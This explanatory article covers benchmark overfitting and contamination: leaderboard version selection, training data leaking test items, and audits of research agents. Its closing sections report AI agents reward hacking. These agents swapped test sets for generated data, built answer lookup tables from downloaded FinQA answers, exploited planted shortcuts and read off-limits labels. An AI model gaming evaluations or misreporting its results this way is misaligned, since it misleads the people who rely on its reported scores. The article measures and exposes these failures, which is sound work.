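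The organizers said the extra submissions could have let the team pick the best of many nearly identical models and use test results to decide what to work on next. They called the first advantage small but potentially significant, which seems right for a large test set. With 100,000 images and an error rate of 5 percent, the best of 200 equally good models with independent errors would appear about 0.19 percentage points better than it is. Similar models would gain less. The second advantage is adaptive, and the organizers could not measure it.

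The organizers declared the team's results not directly comparable with others and asked Baidu to stay out of the competition for 12 months. The team's leader, Ren Wu, apologized for what the team's message called a mistake. Baidu dismissed Wu after an internal inquiry. Wu told Enterprise Technology (2015, now on AIwire) that the team had broken no rules and that the cheating allegation was baseless.

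The same advantage can arise without secret accounts. Fregonara and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which a single model, deliberately tuned on the test set, reached the top ranks of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard for language models, has no fixed test set. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The Arena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the difference between two models' scores determines how often one should beat the other. A model with a 50-point lead should win about 57 percent of the time.

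Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on two million of these comparisons and found that a few companies had tested several unreleased versions of their models at once and could then choose to publish only one version's score. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4.

Singh and colleagues and the Arena's operator, LMArena, disagree about how much this choice inflates the published score. In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points, though a summary box in the same paper gives about 100 points for ten versions. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, it objects that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much variation Singh and colleagues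 assumed, and that they mixed real differences between versions with luck.

The objection is largely right about luck. A gain of 50 points from the best of 20 implies a standard deviation of about 27 points between versions. Singh and colleagues also tested this on the Arena itself by submitting the same model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, each with a margin of error of about 20 points. If those are 95 percent margins, the standard error is about 10 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 20 points too high. The error shrinks with more votes, so LMArena's figure of 11 points is also plausible.

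Real differences between versions can add much more. Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models ranked between them. Part of that gap may be luck, but choosing a version that voters really prefer doesn't inflate the score. It can still make the ranking unfair, because a company that tries 27 versions will tend to place higher than an equally capable company that tries one. The chosen version may also suit the Arena's voters better than it suits other users.

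LMArena answers that any developer may test as many versions as its capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. It adds that the effect of luck on a score fades after release, because new votes act as a fresh test set. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, LMArena planned to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived.

Fresh votes correct the published score but do not reveal the scores a company withheld. The programmer Simon Willison criticized the Arena's first replies for not addressing this complaint. Singh and colleagues recommend publishing every score and limiting each company to, for example, three private versions at a time. Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's contributors work for Cohere, which enters its own models, and LMArena is defending its own leaderboard.

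### Do private test sets last longer?

A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models. In their ICML paper *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied saturation in 60 language model benchmarks and rated 29 as highly saturated. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public and private test data, and they advise against relying on private test sets alone.

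Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the data are compatible with either a large benefit from privacy or none. If two of those four were saturated, for instance, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7 to 93 percent.

Akhtar and colleagues found that a benchmark's age and the size of its test set had the most consistent links with saturation. The link with age was weak on its own. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, and the trend was not statistically significant.

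The link with size is partly built into their measure. They divide the gap between the first and fifth models by its standard error to get R, and define the saturation index as exp(−R²). A larger test set makes the standard error smaller, so the same gap gives a lower index.

The count of 29 also depends on an unusual standard error. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate it as if a test set of n questions had only √n. If the first and fifth models score 90 and 88 percent on 10,000 questions, the index is 0.82, which counts as high saturation. With the ordinary standard error, the gap is more than four standard errors and the index is almost zero. When they tried the ordinary formula, only 18 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of five, although the order of the benchmarks remained similar.

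Saturation can occur without adaptive overfitting, because scores also bunch together when models master a task, which can happen just as easily on a private test set as on a public one. Keeping the questions private makes it harder to train on them, but developers can still adapt to the scores, as in the majority-vote attack, which works without reading any questions.

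## Keeping test questions out of language models' training data

Developers can also raise a language model's score, often by accident, by training it on the test questions and answers. They train these models on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the web, where many benchmarks are posted. This kind of leakage, in which the training data contains test items or close variants of them, is called contamination. It breaks the independence condition just as duplicates do in ordinary data sets. But outsiders usually can't search for the copies, because most developers keep their training data secret.

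### How test questions reach the training data

The simplest way for test questions to enter training data is through a web crawl. Researchers post a benchmark, other people copy its questions into papers and blog posts, and a crawler collects the copies. Answers can also enter through code repositories, because some programming benchmarks consist of real bugs from public software projects. A model trained on a project's later code has trained on the fixes, even if the model's developer never downloaded the benchmark.

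Developers also use synthetic data, which a language model writes, often by rephrasing existing text. If that text is a benchmark, the synthetic data contains the same questions in different words. Many data sets are built from other data sets, so a mistake in one can spread to others. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) reports that at least 49.5 percent of the test set of ZebraLogic, a benchmark of logic puzzles, appeared word for word in training data for Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Olmo's developers, who had reported scores on ZebraLogic, have since corrected the data, but anyone who built on an earlier copy could still have the puzzles.

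### Why text filters miss rephrased questions

Developers usually filter training data by searching it for n-grams (runs of n consecutive words or tokens) that also occur in a benchmark. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a program that samples n-grams at regular intervals from each training document, looks them up in an index of benchmark text and removes the matches. The developers concentrated this filtering on the later stages of training because earlier research suggested that models memorize the most near the end.

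A filter of this kind can't recognize a question that has been reworded or translated. For example, "A train travels 60 miles in 1.5 hours. What is its average speed?" and "Find the mean speed of a bus that takes 90 minutes to cover 60 miles" have the same solution but share no run of more than two words.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched for such semantic duplicates in all of Olmo 3's post-training data and 1 percent of its pretraining data. They converted each text to a list of numbers that represents its meaning, found the training texts closest to each test item, and had a language model judge whether they matched. Every problem in MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9 percent of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. No single filter removed more than 6.5 percent of the duplicates, and all the filters together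 removed 10.9 percent for CodeForces and 0.6 percent for MBPP.

These figures depend on a broad definition of a duplicate, which covers any training text that contains the same task, a more general one, or the key idea. One of the MBPP matches is code for flattening a nested list, which programmers would write whether or not MBPP existed. Filtering out all such text would remove ordinary practice material as well as copied test questions.

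In a second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues trained models on duplicates of half of a benchmark and tested them on both halves. On MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training items, the rate the team had estimated for real data, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. These gains show how much duplicates could raise a MuSR score. They are not evidence that Olmo's score was inflated, because the search had found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's data.

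The gains mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, which suggests the models had learned something specific to each test. This evidence is weak for MuSR because the related benchmark was so hard that the model scored close to chance.

### What each check can show

| Check | What a positive result shows | What the check can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Text overlap | The training data contain the wording of test items | Paraphrases and translations; it also requires the data |
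| Marker strings | A marked file was probably in the training data | Copies without the marker |
| Completing a test item | The model probably trained on that text | Items it learned from but cannot recite |
| Fresh or altered questions | The score does not carry over | New questions may simply be harder |
| Membership inference | The model finds the text unusually predictable | Items that appeared only a few times |

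A marker string, or canary, is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files. Developers can discard any document that contains it, and researchers can test whether a model reproduces it. Neither check detects copies or rewrites of the questions that omit the marker.

In a completion test, researchers give the model part of a test item, or only its name, and check whether it produces the rest. A long exact match is strong evidence that the item was in the training data, especially if the match includes arbitrary details such as a typing error. Short or predictable items can match by chance. Failure to complete an item is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen it, because a model may have learned the answer from a paraphrase without being able to recite the original.

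Researchers can alter test questions to check whether a high score depends on familiar wording. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reran 89 programming tasks with changed requirements or starting code. The share of successful attempts fell from 83.8 to 68.0 percent for Kimi-K3.1-Pro and from 75.8 to 62.5 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Contamination could explain these drops, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder, as with the new ImageNet images. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need to test a model known to be free of contamination. If its success rate fell much less, difficulty alone could not explain the other models' drops.

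Membership inference uses the probabilities a model assigns to a text to guess whether the text was in its training data. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested four such methods on a model with known contamination. The AUC for telling contaminated questions from clean ones was only 0.52 to 0.56 for questions that had appeared once in training, 0.66 to 0.79 for those that had appeared 16 times, and at least 0.98 for those that had appeared 64 or more times.

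To check whether a model was trained on a set of test questions, researchers can pool weak signals from many of those questions and compare them with signals from questions the model has not seen. *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (2026) reviews this approach. The comparison can mislead if the two sets differ in style or difficulty. *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026) cites evidence that small changes in wording can change the result.

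### Contamination in tables

Text matching is even less reliable for tables, because the same records circulate under different column names. In *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, Gorla and Puduppully (2026) examined Tabula-8B, a language model trained on about four million tables to predict the value in one column from the others. They tested it on 165 public data sets, then searched its training data for records from the data sets on which it scored highest.

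Eight of the top ten data sets showed some form of contamination. The clearest case was a data set on women's participation in the labor force. The training data contained all 753 test rows with their answers, under slightly different column names, and the model was 99.6 percent accurate.

In another data set, the task was to give the day of the week of an exercise session from its date. None of the data set's records appeared in the training data, but one of its dates appeared with the correct weekday in 844 records from unrelated tables. Gorla and Puduppully call this task leakage. Whether it is a mistake to use such a question depends on what the result is meant to show. A model can legitimately answer from a memorized weekday, but that answer is not evidence that it can reason about tables.

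One evaluation estimated how much training on tables had helped Tabula-8B by comparing it with a model trained on general instructions and some examples of the answer format. Both models had to predict which quarter of the range of outcomes a value fell in. Tabula-8B led by 17.9 points on 12 sets of stock and financial data, which are widely copied online, but had no lead on 14 other sets. This pattern is consistent with memorization. However, some of the stock tasks included a near-copy of the answer among the inputs, so contamination may not explain the whole gap.

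One of the paper's main figures is less informative. On 119 classification data sets, a model trained only on general instructions reached 92.2 percent of Tabula-8B's accuracy, but always guessing the most common class would have reached about 90 percent of it. Tabula-8B beat that baseline by 6.5 percentage points and the other model beat it by 1.6, so training on tables did raise average accuracy, though contaminated data sets account for part of the difference.

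Because the search covered only the highest-scoring data sets, it can't tell us what share of all 165 was contaminated.

### How the number of copies affects the score

*Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of contamination by training models from scratch. Earlier experiments had mostly used multiple-choice tests, while this one required models to write out solutions. The researchers added between 0 and 3,162 copies of the 5,000 test problems from MATH, a competition mathematics benchmark, to ordinary web text. The models had 34 million to 344 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

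With up to ten copies of the test set in the training data, scores stayed near those of clean models. With around 100 copies, scores were close to the maximum. The test set contains about 1.4 million tokens, so 100 copies made up 2 percent of the largest model's training data of about 6.9 billion tokens, and about 20 percent of the smallest model's. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies, as measured by how well they predicted the reference solutions.

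Later training could weaken the effect of contamination. When the team trained contaminated models on up to 16 times as much text, without adding copies of the test set, the models became worse at predicting the test solutions. Fine-tuning on MATH's official training problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies of the test set but hurt those that had seen more, apparently because they forgot solutions they had memorized.

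Long solutions are harder to recite because one wrong token can derail the rest. If every token has a 99 percent chance of being right, a model reproduces a 100-token solution with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent, and a 400-token solution with probability 2 percent. In heavily contaminated models, however, later tokens become easier to predict as the model gets further into a memorized solution. Schaeffer and colleagues approximate the average negative log-probability of the token at position t by

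E + A·t^(−α).

If E is above zero, the chance of reciting a whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is almost zero and α is greater than 1, the errors add up to a finite total, so the chance levels off near exp(−A/(α − 1)) as solutions get longer.

Recitation also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks each token. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40. A sharp drop could therefore be a sign of contamination, though random choices can also disrupt genuine reasoning.

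When the team reworded the problems or changed their numbers, scores fell to almost zero. Spiesberger and colleagues did find gains on unseen questions, but they used very different models. Schaeffer's clean models could solve almost no MATH problems, so the copies had little ability to build on. Spiesberger's team used models with billions of parameters and trained them on worked explanations as well as answers. The threshold of 100 copies therefore should not be applied to large models.

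### Base models that reproduce the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also found direct evidence of contamination in large public models. It tested four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions, on 20 benchmarks. Each prompt contained a few solved examples and a test question. The researchers let the model keep writing after its answer and checked whether it produced other questions from the same test set.

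They counted an item as leaked only if the output contained the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer. They allowed differences in capitalization and spacing, but not paraphrases. In one case, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base answered a problem from HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks, and then wrote out the next four in order, including a typing error from the original.

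The last column below counts every leaked item as wrong, whatever the model answered.

| Base model | HumanEval items leaked | Average score on 20 benchmarks | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It had also reproduced 85.4 percent of OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, and 80.1 percent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. Every model showed 13 to 14 percent leakage on WinoGrande, but the researchers warn that the test's near-identical sentence pairs can produce matches even without leakage.

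The adjusted scores probably underestimate ability, because a model might have solved many leaked items without the leak. ERNIE's GSM8K score drops from 91.2 to 17.2 percent under this rule. All 17.2 points come from the 19.9 percent of items that did not leak, so its accuracy was about 86 percent on those items and about 92 percent on the leaked ones. With these accuracies, the formula for duplicates, λ(a_L − a_C), gives an inflation of about 5 points instead of 74.

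That smaller estimate could be too low, since the model may have trained on items it did not reproduce. The strict rule is enough to show that ERNIE trained on much of the test, but the inflation could be anywhere in this wide range.

The same report looked for traces of hidden tests in programming agents. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output contained possible hidden grading rules on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. An automatic judge identified these cases, and some of the rules may be guessable. In the report's main example, the output included the vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a four-part harmony, but music textbooks contain similar ranges.

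### Correcting a contaminated score

Wei and colleagues propose that developers add some test items to the training data and record which ones. These items show how the model behaves on questions it has memorized, which helps developers estimate the probability that it has memorized any other question.

Suppose a test has 100 questions. A model trained on 30 of them gets all 30 right, along with 42 of the other 70, for a score of 72 percent. Dropping the 30 leaves 42 out of 70, or 60 percent. This is a good estimate of the model's score without contamination if the 30 were a random selection. But if they were unusually hard, and the model would have solved only six of them without training on them, the correct score is 48 percent.

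The correction therefore needs two estimates for each question i. One is mᵢ, the probability that the question was contaminated, and the other is cᵢ, the probability that a clean model would have answered it correctly. With yᵢ = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the corrected score is the average over all questions of

mᵢcᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)yᵢ.

The formula uses the model's actual answer for a question that is certainly clean, and the estimated chance of a correct answer for one that is certainly contaminated. In the example, this gives (42 + 6)/100, or 48 percent.

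The team tested several corrections on pairs of models with 8 billion parameters. One model in each pair had trained on questions from five benchmarks, each repeated up to 256 times, and the other had not. The corrections were meant to recover the second model's score. In simulated tests of 500 questions, 30 percent of them contaminated, this combined estimate did best under many of the conditions tried.

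About ten known items were enough to calibrate the simpler ways of estimating mᵢ. Estimating cᵢ took far more data, and doing so matters most when the contaminated questions are unusually hard or easy. The method requires the developer's cooperation and uses up the test items that are added. Its detectors work poorly for questions that appeared only once in the training data.

### The retirement of SWE-bench Verified

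SWE-bench Verified contains 500 software problems from 12 public Python projects. The model gets a description of a bug and the code from before the fix, and its changes must pass a set of hidden tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 23, 2026) announced that the company had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. The reasons were faulty tests, which lower scores, and contamination, which raises them.

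OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem and found serious faults in 59.4 percent. Some tests required details that the problem description did not mention, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features outside the stated task. The 59.4 percent applies only to these difficult problems and amounts to about 82 of them, or 16 percent of the benchmark.

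If those 82 were impossible to solve fairly, the highest fair score would be about 84 percent. The best published score had reached 80.9 percent, so faulty tests could explain much of the recent slowdown in progress.

Contamination can help a model pass an unfair test by supplying a detail that the task description leaves out. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden test required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that a later version of the software had introduced it. The model could have learned this from public release notes without seeing the benchmark, but the information still dated from after the bug was fixed.

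To look for more direct evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. GPT-5 had the solutions, so a separate judge checked the strongest cases to confirm that it had not given too much away. All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so from a task's ID number alone.

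OpenAI gives examples but no count of contaminated tasks, so the effect on scores is unknown. It recommended SWE-bench Pro over SWE-bench Verified because the same search found fewer and milder cases there. The research group Epoch AI now labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" on its page about the benchmark.

### GPQA questions in an open model

In July 2026 a German consortium released Soofi S, a language model for German and English, along with much of its training data. People outside the project found German and English rephrasings of questions from GPQA, a difficult science benchmark, in the data. The consortium confirmed the finding and revised its technical report, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026).

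The questions came from a collection called QA-base, which was supposed to contain paraphrases of the training portions of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has no training portion, but its whole test set is stored under the default label "train", and the consortium's software selected data by that label. An audit found the same mistake for three other benchmarks, none of which the report had used for evaluation.

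QA-base made up about 0.05 percent of the data for the later stage of training. During that stage, the model's score on GPQA-Diamond, a subset of the benchmark, rose gradually from 32.3 to 43.4 percent. The developers noticed nothing unusual, because other scores rose by similar amounts. It is unclear how much contamination contributed to the 11-point rise, because nobody has reported training the same model without the leaked questions.

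Soofi S's uneven leads over another model might have raised suspicion. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), the original release reported a 9.6-point lead on GPQA-Diamond over Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. The revised report shows leads of only 1.1 points on the science and technology questions of MMLU and 1.2 points on ARC-Challenge, another science benchmark.

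Droste and colleagues removed the GPQA results, recalculated the averages for all 16 models and published a corrected QA-base. They also stopped selecting data by label and switched to a checked list of permitted data for each benchmark, which addresses the cause directly. Their other new safeguard, an n-gram comparison with all the test questions, could easily miss rephrased questions like the ones in QA-base.

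Nicolas Flores-Herr, an advisor to the project, said the incident showed that openness works, because outsiders could find the error only by reading the data. The Decoder also reports that the company Ellamind confirmed the model's results on test data it had withheld from training. Ellamind belongs to the consortium, so this was not an independent check.

The corrections do not remove what the model learned from the GPQA questions. Even the data that was meant to be in QA-base could raise scores on the 25 benchmarks without improving related skills, as in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues.

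### Answers found during the test

Some language models can search the web while they work, so a benchmark's answers can leak even if they were never in the training data. *Search time Contamination* defines this kind of leak as retrieving clues that come from the evaluation set.

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had, in a few cases, reached an answer in an unintended way on BrowseComp, a benchmark that tests whether models can find obscure facts online. Anthropic corrected the affected scores in the model's system card, the document that describes its tests.

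Anthropic found 11 such cases in a setup with several copies of the model working together. It blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, and the model still got eight right. The score fell from 86.81 to 86.57 percent. Marking all 11 wrong would have lowered the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. For a setup with one copy, Anthropic marked three affected answers wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 percent.

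Here, blocking a web page removes the leak, so the question can be rerun. Developers can't remove a memorized answer from a trained model so easily. Blocking has to continue for as long as people post new copies of the answers.

### Private, dated and regenerated tests

| Defense | How it helps | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Private test | Crawlers cannot collect the questions | Expert time; outsiders cannot inspect the test |
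| Dated test | The questions are newer than the training data | A constant supply of new questions; scores from different dates are hard to compare |
| Regenerated test | Memorized answers no longer fit | Every new version needs a checked answer; difficulty may change |

Private tests protect best against accidental contamination. OpenAI uses them in GDPval, for which professionals write tasks in their own fields and trained reviewers grade the answers. This takes far more work than collecting existing problems from the web. Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. Outsiders would have had trouble finding the errors in SWE-bench Verified if its problems had been private. The test's owner must also prevent leaks when sending questions to a company's model. It is still unclear whether private tests stay useful for longer than public ones, because Akhtar and colleagues could examine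 only a few private tests.

A dated test uses questions written after a model's training data were collected. It works only if the developer accurately reports when collection ended and the questions don't repeat older ones, as those in a recent exam can. The protection ends when a later model trains on the questions, so they need to be replaced regularly. A new set may be harder or easier than the last, so researchers should run old and new models on the same set before claiming progress.

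Researchers can regenerate a test by changing the numbers, wording or requirements of its questions. For arithmetic, a program can easily do this and calculate the new answers. For software tasks, someone also has to update the reference solutions and hidden tests. Changing only the wording leaves the old answer correct, so a model that has learned the question's content may still give that answer. Changing the numbers prevents this, but a model can still benefit from training on the same type of problem.

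## Checking experiments run by AI agents

Language models now run machine learning experiments as research agents, which write code, run it, read the output and decide what to try next, often for hours without supervision. An agent can try hundreds of variants, and the best score among them is too high, as it is whenever a winner is picked from many runs. The test files may be in the agent's working folder, where it can read them. The agent may also write the final report and leave out the runs it discarded.

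Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that carry out a whole research project, from idea to finished paper. The researchers looked for four problems: picking easy benchmarks, leaking test data into training, reporting only flattering metrics, and choosing results by their test scores. To rule out contamination, they invented a task in which a hidden rule accepts or rejects sequences of colored shapes. Both systems ran on language models available in 2025, so newer agents may behave differently.

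### A leakage test with noisy labels

The leakage test makes the highest honest score known in advance:

1. Take a two-class data set with correct labels, and set aside a test set.
2. Flip a known share q of the test labels at random, without telling the agent.
3. Have the agent build a classifier and report its test accuracy.
4. Check whether the reported accuracy is clearly above 1 − q.

Suppose a classifier gives the true label for a share a of the examples. The scoring program marks it right when it gives the true label and nobody flipped it, or when it gives the wrong label and somebody did. Its expected accuracy is therefore

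a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q.

If q is below one half, this has a maximum of 1 − q, at a = 1. Random flips have no pattern to learn, so a higher score requires either luck or information about the flipped labels.

For example, if each of 10,000 test labels is flipped with a probability of 10 percent, a perfect classifier has an expected accuracy of 90 percent, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/10,000), or 0.3 points. It would score above 90.5 percent by chance about one time in 20, and above 90.9 percent about one time in 700. With 500 test examples, the standard error is 1.3 points, and a score would have to reach about 94 percent to be as suspicious as 90.9 percent is with 10,000. Flipping exactly 10 percent of the labels removes nearly all of this variation. A perfect classifier then scores exactly 90 percent, and an imperfect one that hasn't used the test labels could beat that by a few answers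 at most.

Luo and colleagues flipped 20 or 30 percent of the labels in a test set of 10,000 examples, and sometimes in the training set as well. Each system completed 20 runs. Agent Laboratory exceeded the accuracy cap once, scoring 71 percent against a cap of 70. On the full test set, that score would be 2.2 standard errors above the cap, but the code showed that the system had used only part of the data. On 1,000 examples, it would be less than one standard error above the cap.

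The AI Scientist v2 reported scores above the cap in five runs, including 100 percent in three of them. Luo and colleagues found no sign that either system had looked at the test labels. In those five runs, The AI Scientist v2 had replaced the test set with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. A smaller sample is very unlikely to explain a perfect score, because even a perfect classifier would match all 50 labels in a sample with 20 percent noise only about once in 70,000 attempts. The runs with perfect scores probably used generated data with clean labels.

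The test misses any leakage that leaves the score at or below the cap. Seven of Agent Laboratory's runs scored under 54 percent, close to guessing. With 20 percent noise, the cap is 80 percent, and a system that copied 60 percent of the test labels and guessed the rest would score only about that much.

### Choosing results by their test scores

Both systems have a component that compares finished runs and picks the most promising one. Luo and colleagues took five runs from each of 20 projects, chosen so that the runs ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores. They then reassigned the test scores in reverse order and changed nothing else. A component that ignored test scores would have made the same choices as before.

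| Run picked | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best validation score | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst validation score | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 choices. Both systems tuned on the test set, and The AI Scientist v2 did so heavily. This happened because the software gave test scores to the component that made the choice, so developers can fix the problem by withholding those scores.

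The other two problems looked more like carelessness than selective reporting. When Agent Laboratory had to choose four of 20 benchmarks, it took the first four on the list in 82.4 percent of cases, although Luo and colleagues shuffled the list each time. The AI Scientist v2 made 18.0 percent of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels. This rose to 47.1 percent when the prompt included the best known score on each benchmark, and easy benchmarks had higher scores. Neither system favored the one of two metrics that made its results look better, but the order of the metrics in the prompt affected which ones Agent Laboratory reported.

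### What logs and code add to the finished paper

In the label-noise experiment, Agent Laboratory's papers did not mention that one run had used a subset of the data and another had used synthetic data. The synthetic-data run's score of 66 percent was not suspicious, because it was below the run's cap of 70 percent. Luo and colleagues found the substitution by reading the code and logs.

They then measured how much these records help an automatic auditor. For each of the four problems, they assembled 200 projects, half of them with the problem, and asked a language model to classify them. Some problems were rare, so they planted them by hand. Given only the paper, the auditor was right 51.4 percent of the time, which is close to chance. With the logs and code, it was right 74.0 percent of the time. The gain was largest for data leakage, where accuracy rose from 45.5 to 80.0 percent.

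Even with all the records, the auditor flagged 30 percent of the sound projects. If one project in ten had a problem, fewer than a quarter of the auditor's flags would be correct. The flags could help people decide which projects to inspect first, but a flag alone is weak evidence of a problem.

In *AIRA2*, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran their research agent on 20 tasks taken from recent papers, and it beat the best recorded result on 11. When they read the code, they found integrity problems in five of the 11 that were not visible in the scores. On FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had downloaded the answers from the web and built a lookup table, which gave it a perfect score of 1.0 against a previous best of 0.78. Other cases were less clear, such as choosing a pretrained model that had probably seen the benchmark.

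### Shortcuts planted in the data

In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents use a shortcut when an honest method is also available. They gave seven agents small prediction tasks. Each task had a public test set that the agent could score itself on and a hidden test set without the shortcut. Two language models then judged whether each of 1,258 runs ended in reward hacking, meaning the agent raised its score without getting better at the intended task. The judges also saw the scores on the hidden test sets.

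| Planted shortcut | How it raises the public score | Share of runs with reward hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | The same users or devices appear in both sets, so the agent can look up their past values | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Each public test row has close copies in the training set with the same answer | 72.5% |
| No signal | The labels are coin flips, so only fitting the public test labels can reliably beat 50 percent | 16.3% |

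The overall rate was 57.1 percent. Rates for individual models ranged from 20.8 percent for Kimi K2.5, which recorded no experiments in more than half its runs, to 76.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

In the entity task, about 40 percent of the variance in the target comes from the features, 40 percent from a fixed offset for each entity and 20 percent from noise. A perfect model of the features leaves 60 percent of the variance unexplained, for a typical error of √0.6, or 0.77 standard deviations of the target. Each entity has four training rows, and predicting the average of their targets leaves about 0.2 + 0.2/4 = 0.25 of the variance unexplained, for an error of 0.5. A new entity has no training rows to average, and predicting the overall average gives an error of 1.

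This lookup is a mistake only if the claim covers new entities, and the basic instructions did not mention new entities. The runs with an added validity rule are better evidence because the rule told agents not to count gains from leakage, duplicates or entity overlap as successes. Reward hacking still occurred in 54.0 percent of these runs, compared with 60.2 percent of runs without the rule.

Most of that small drop came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2 to 37.8 percent. The rule often changed what agents wrote more than what they submitted. In matched pairs of runs where the agent used the shortcut both with and without the rule, it called the method invalid in 9.7 percent of runs without the rule and 26.5 percent with it. Asking agents to judge the validity of every experiment as they logged it did not help either. Among runs with at least one logged experiment, the rate was 56.3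 percent with this request and 55.6 percent without it.

Data set size made more difference. The rate fell from 70.7 percent with 100 rows to 47.9 percent with 100,000, though it did not fall on the entity task. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger data sets make the honest signal easier to fit.

The low reward hacking rate on the no-signal task understates how often agents broke the rules. Agents often read the public test labels and used them to compare models, even though the instructions had put those labels off limits. The judges did not count this as reward hacking if the submitted model did not exploit the labels and scored near chance on the hidden set.

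### Validation scores and final test scores

When software keeps the test set hidden, the gap between validation and test scores is often modest. In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) ran six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks, for 324 runs of 100 steps each. On a scale where 1 is the full range of the metric, each agent improved test scores by an average of between 0.13 and 0.19. The average gap between validation and test improvement was 0.025 to 0.045, or 13 to 30 percent of each agent's test improvement. Zou and colleagues ignored the direction of the gap, so some of it is due to chance rather than inflated validation scores.

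*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* shows how much agents' access to validation data matters. Across eight data sets, agents that could submit models for scoring but could not open the validation data got validation scores close to their scores on a hidden set. The researchers then gave agents the validation examples and told them to maximize the score by any means. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10 percent better than the result on the hidden set. Some agents had trained on the validation examples.

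An unreliable scoring procedure can also mislead an agent. Hambardzumyan and colleagues compared two versions of their agent on 30 Kaggle competitions, measuring the percentage of human entrants each would have beaten. In one version, the agent made its own validation splits and reported its own scores. In the other, a separate program scored every model on the same hidden examples, and the model to submit was chosen using a second hidden set.

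| Scoring procedure | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agent scores itself | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Separate program, fixed hidden sets | 71.8 | 76.0 |

(The paper's text gives slightly smaller differences, of 13.0 and 18.4 points.)

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the difference to noise, such as lucky splits and faulty scoring code, rather than to memorized validation data. As evidence, they found that choosing the final model on the set used during the search worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched set. The new procedure changed several things at once, so the experiment does not show how much each change contributed.

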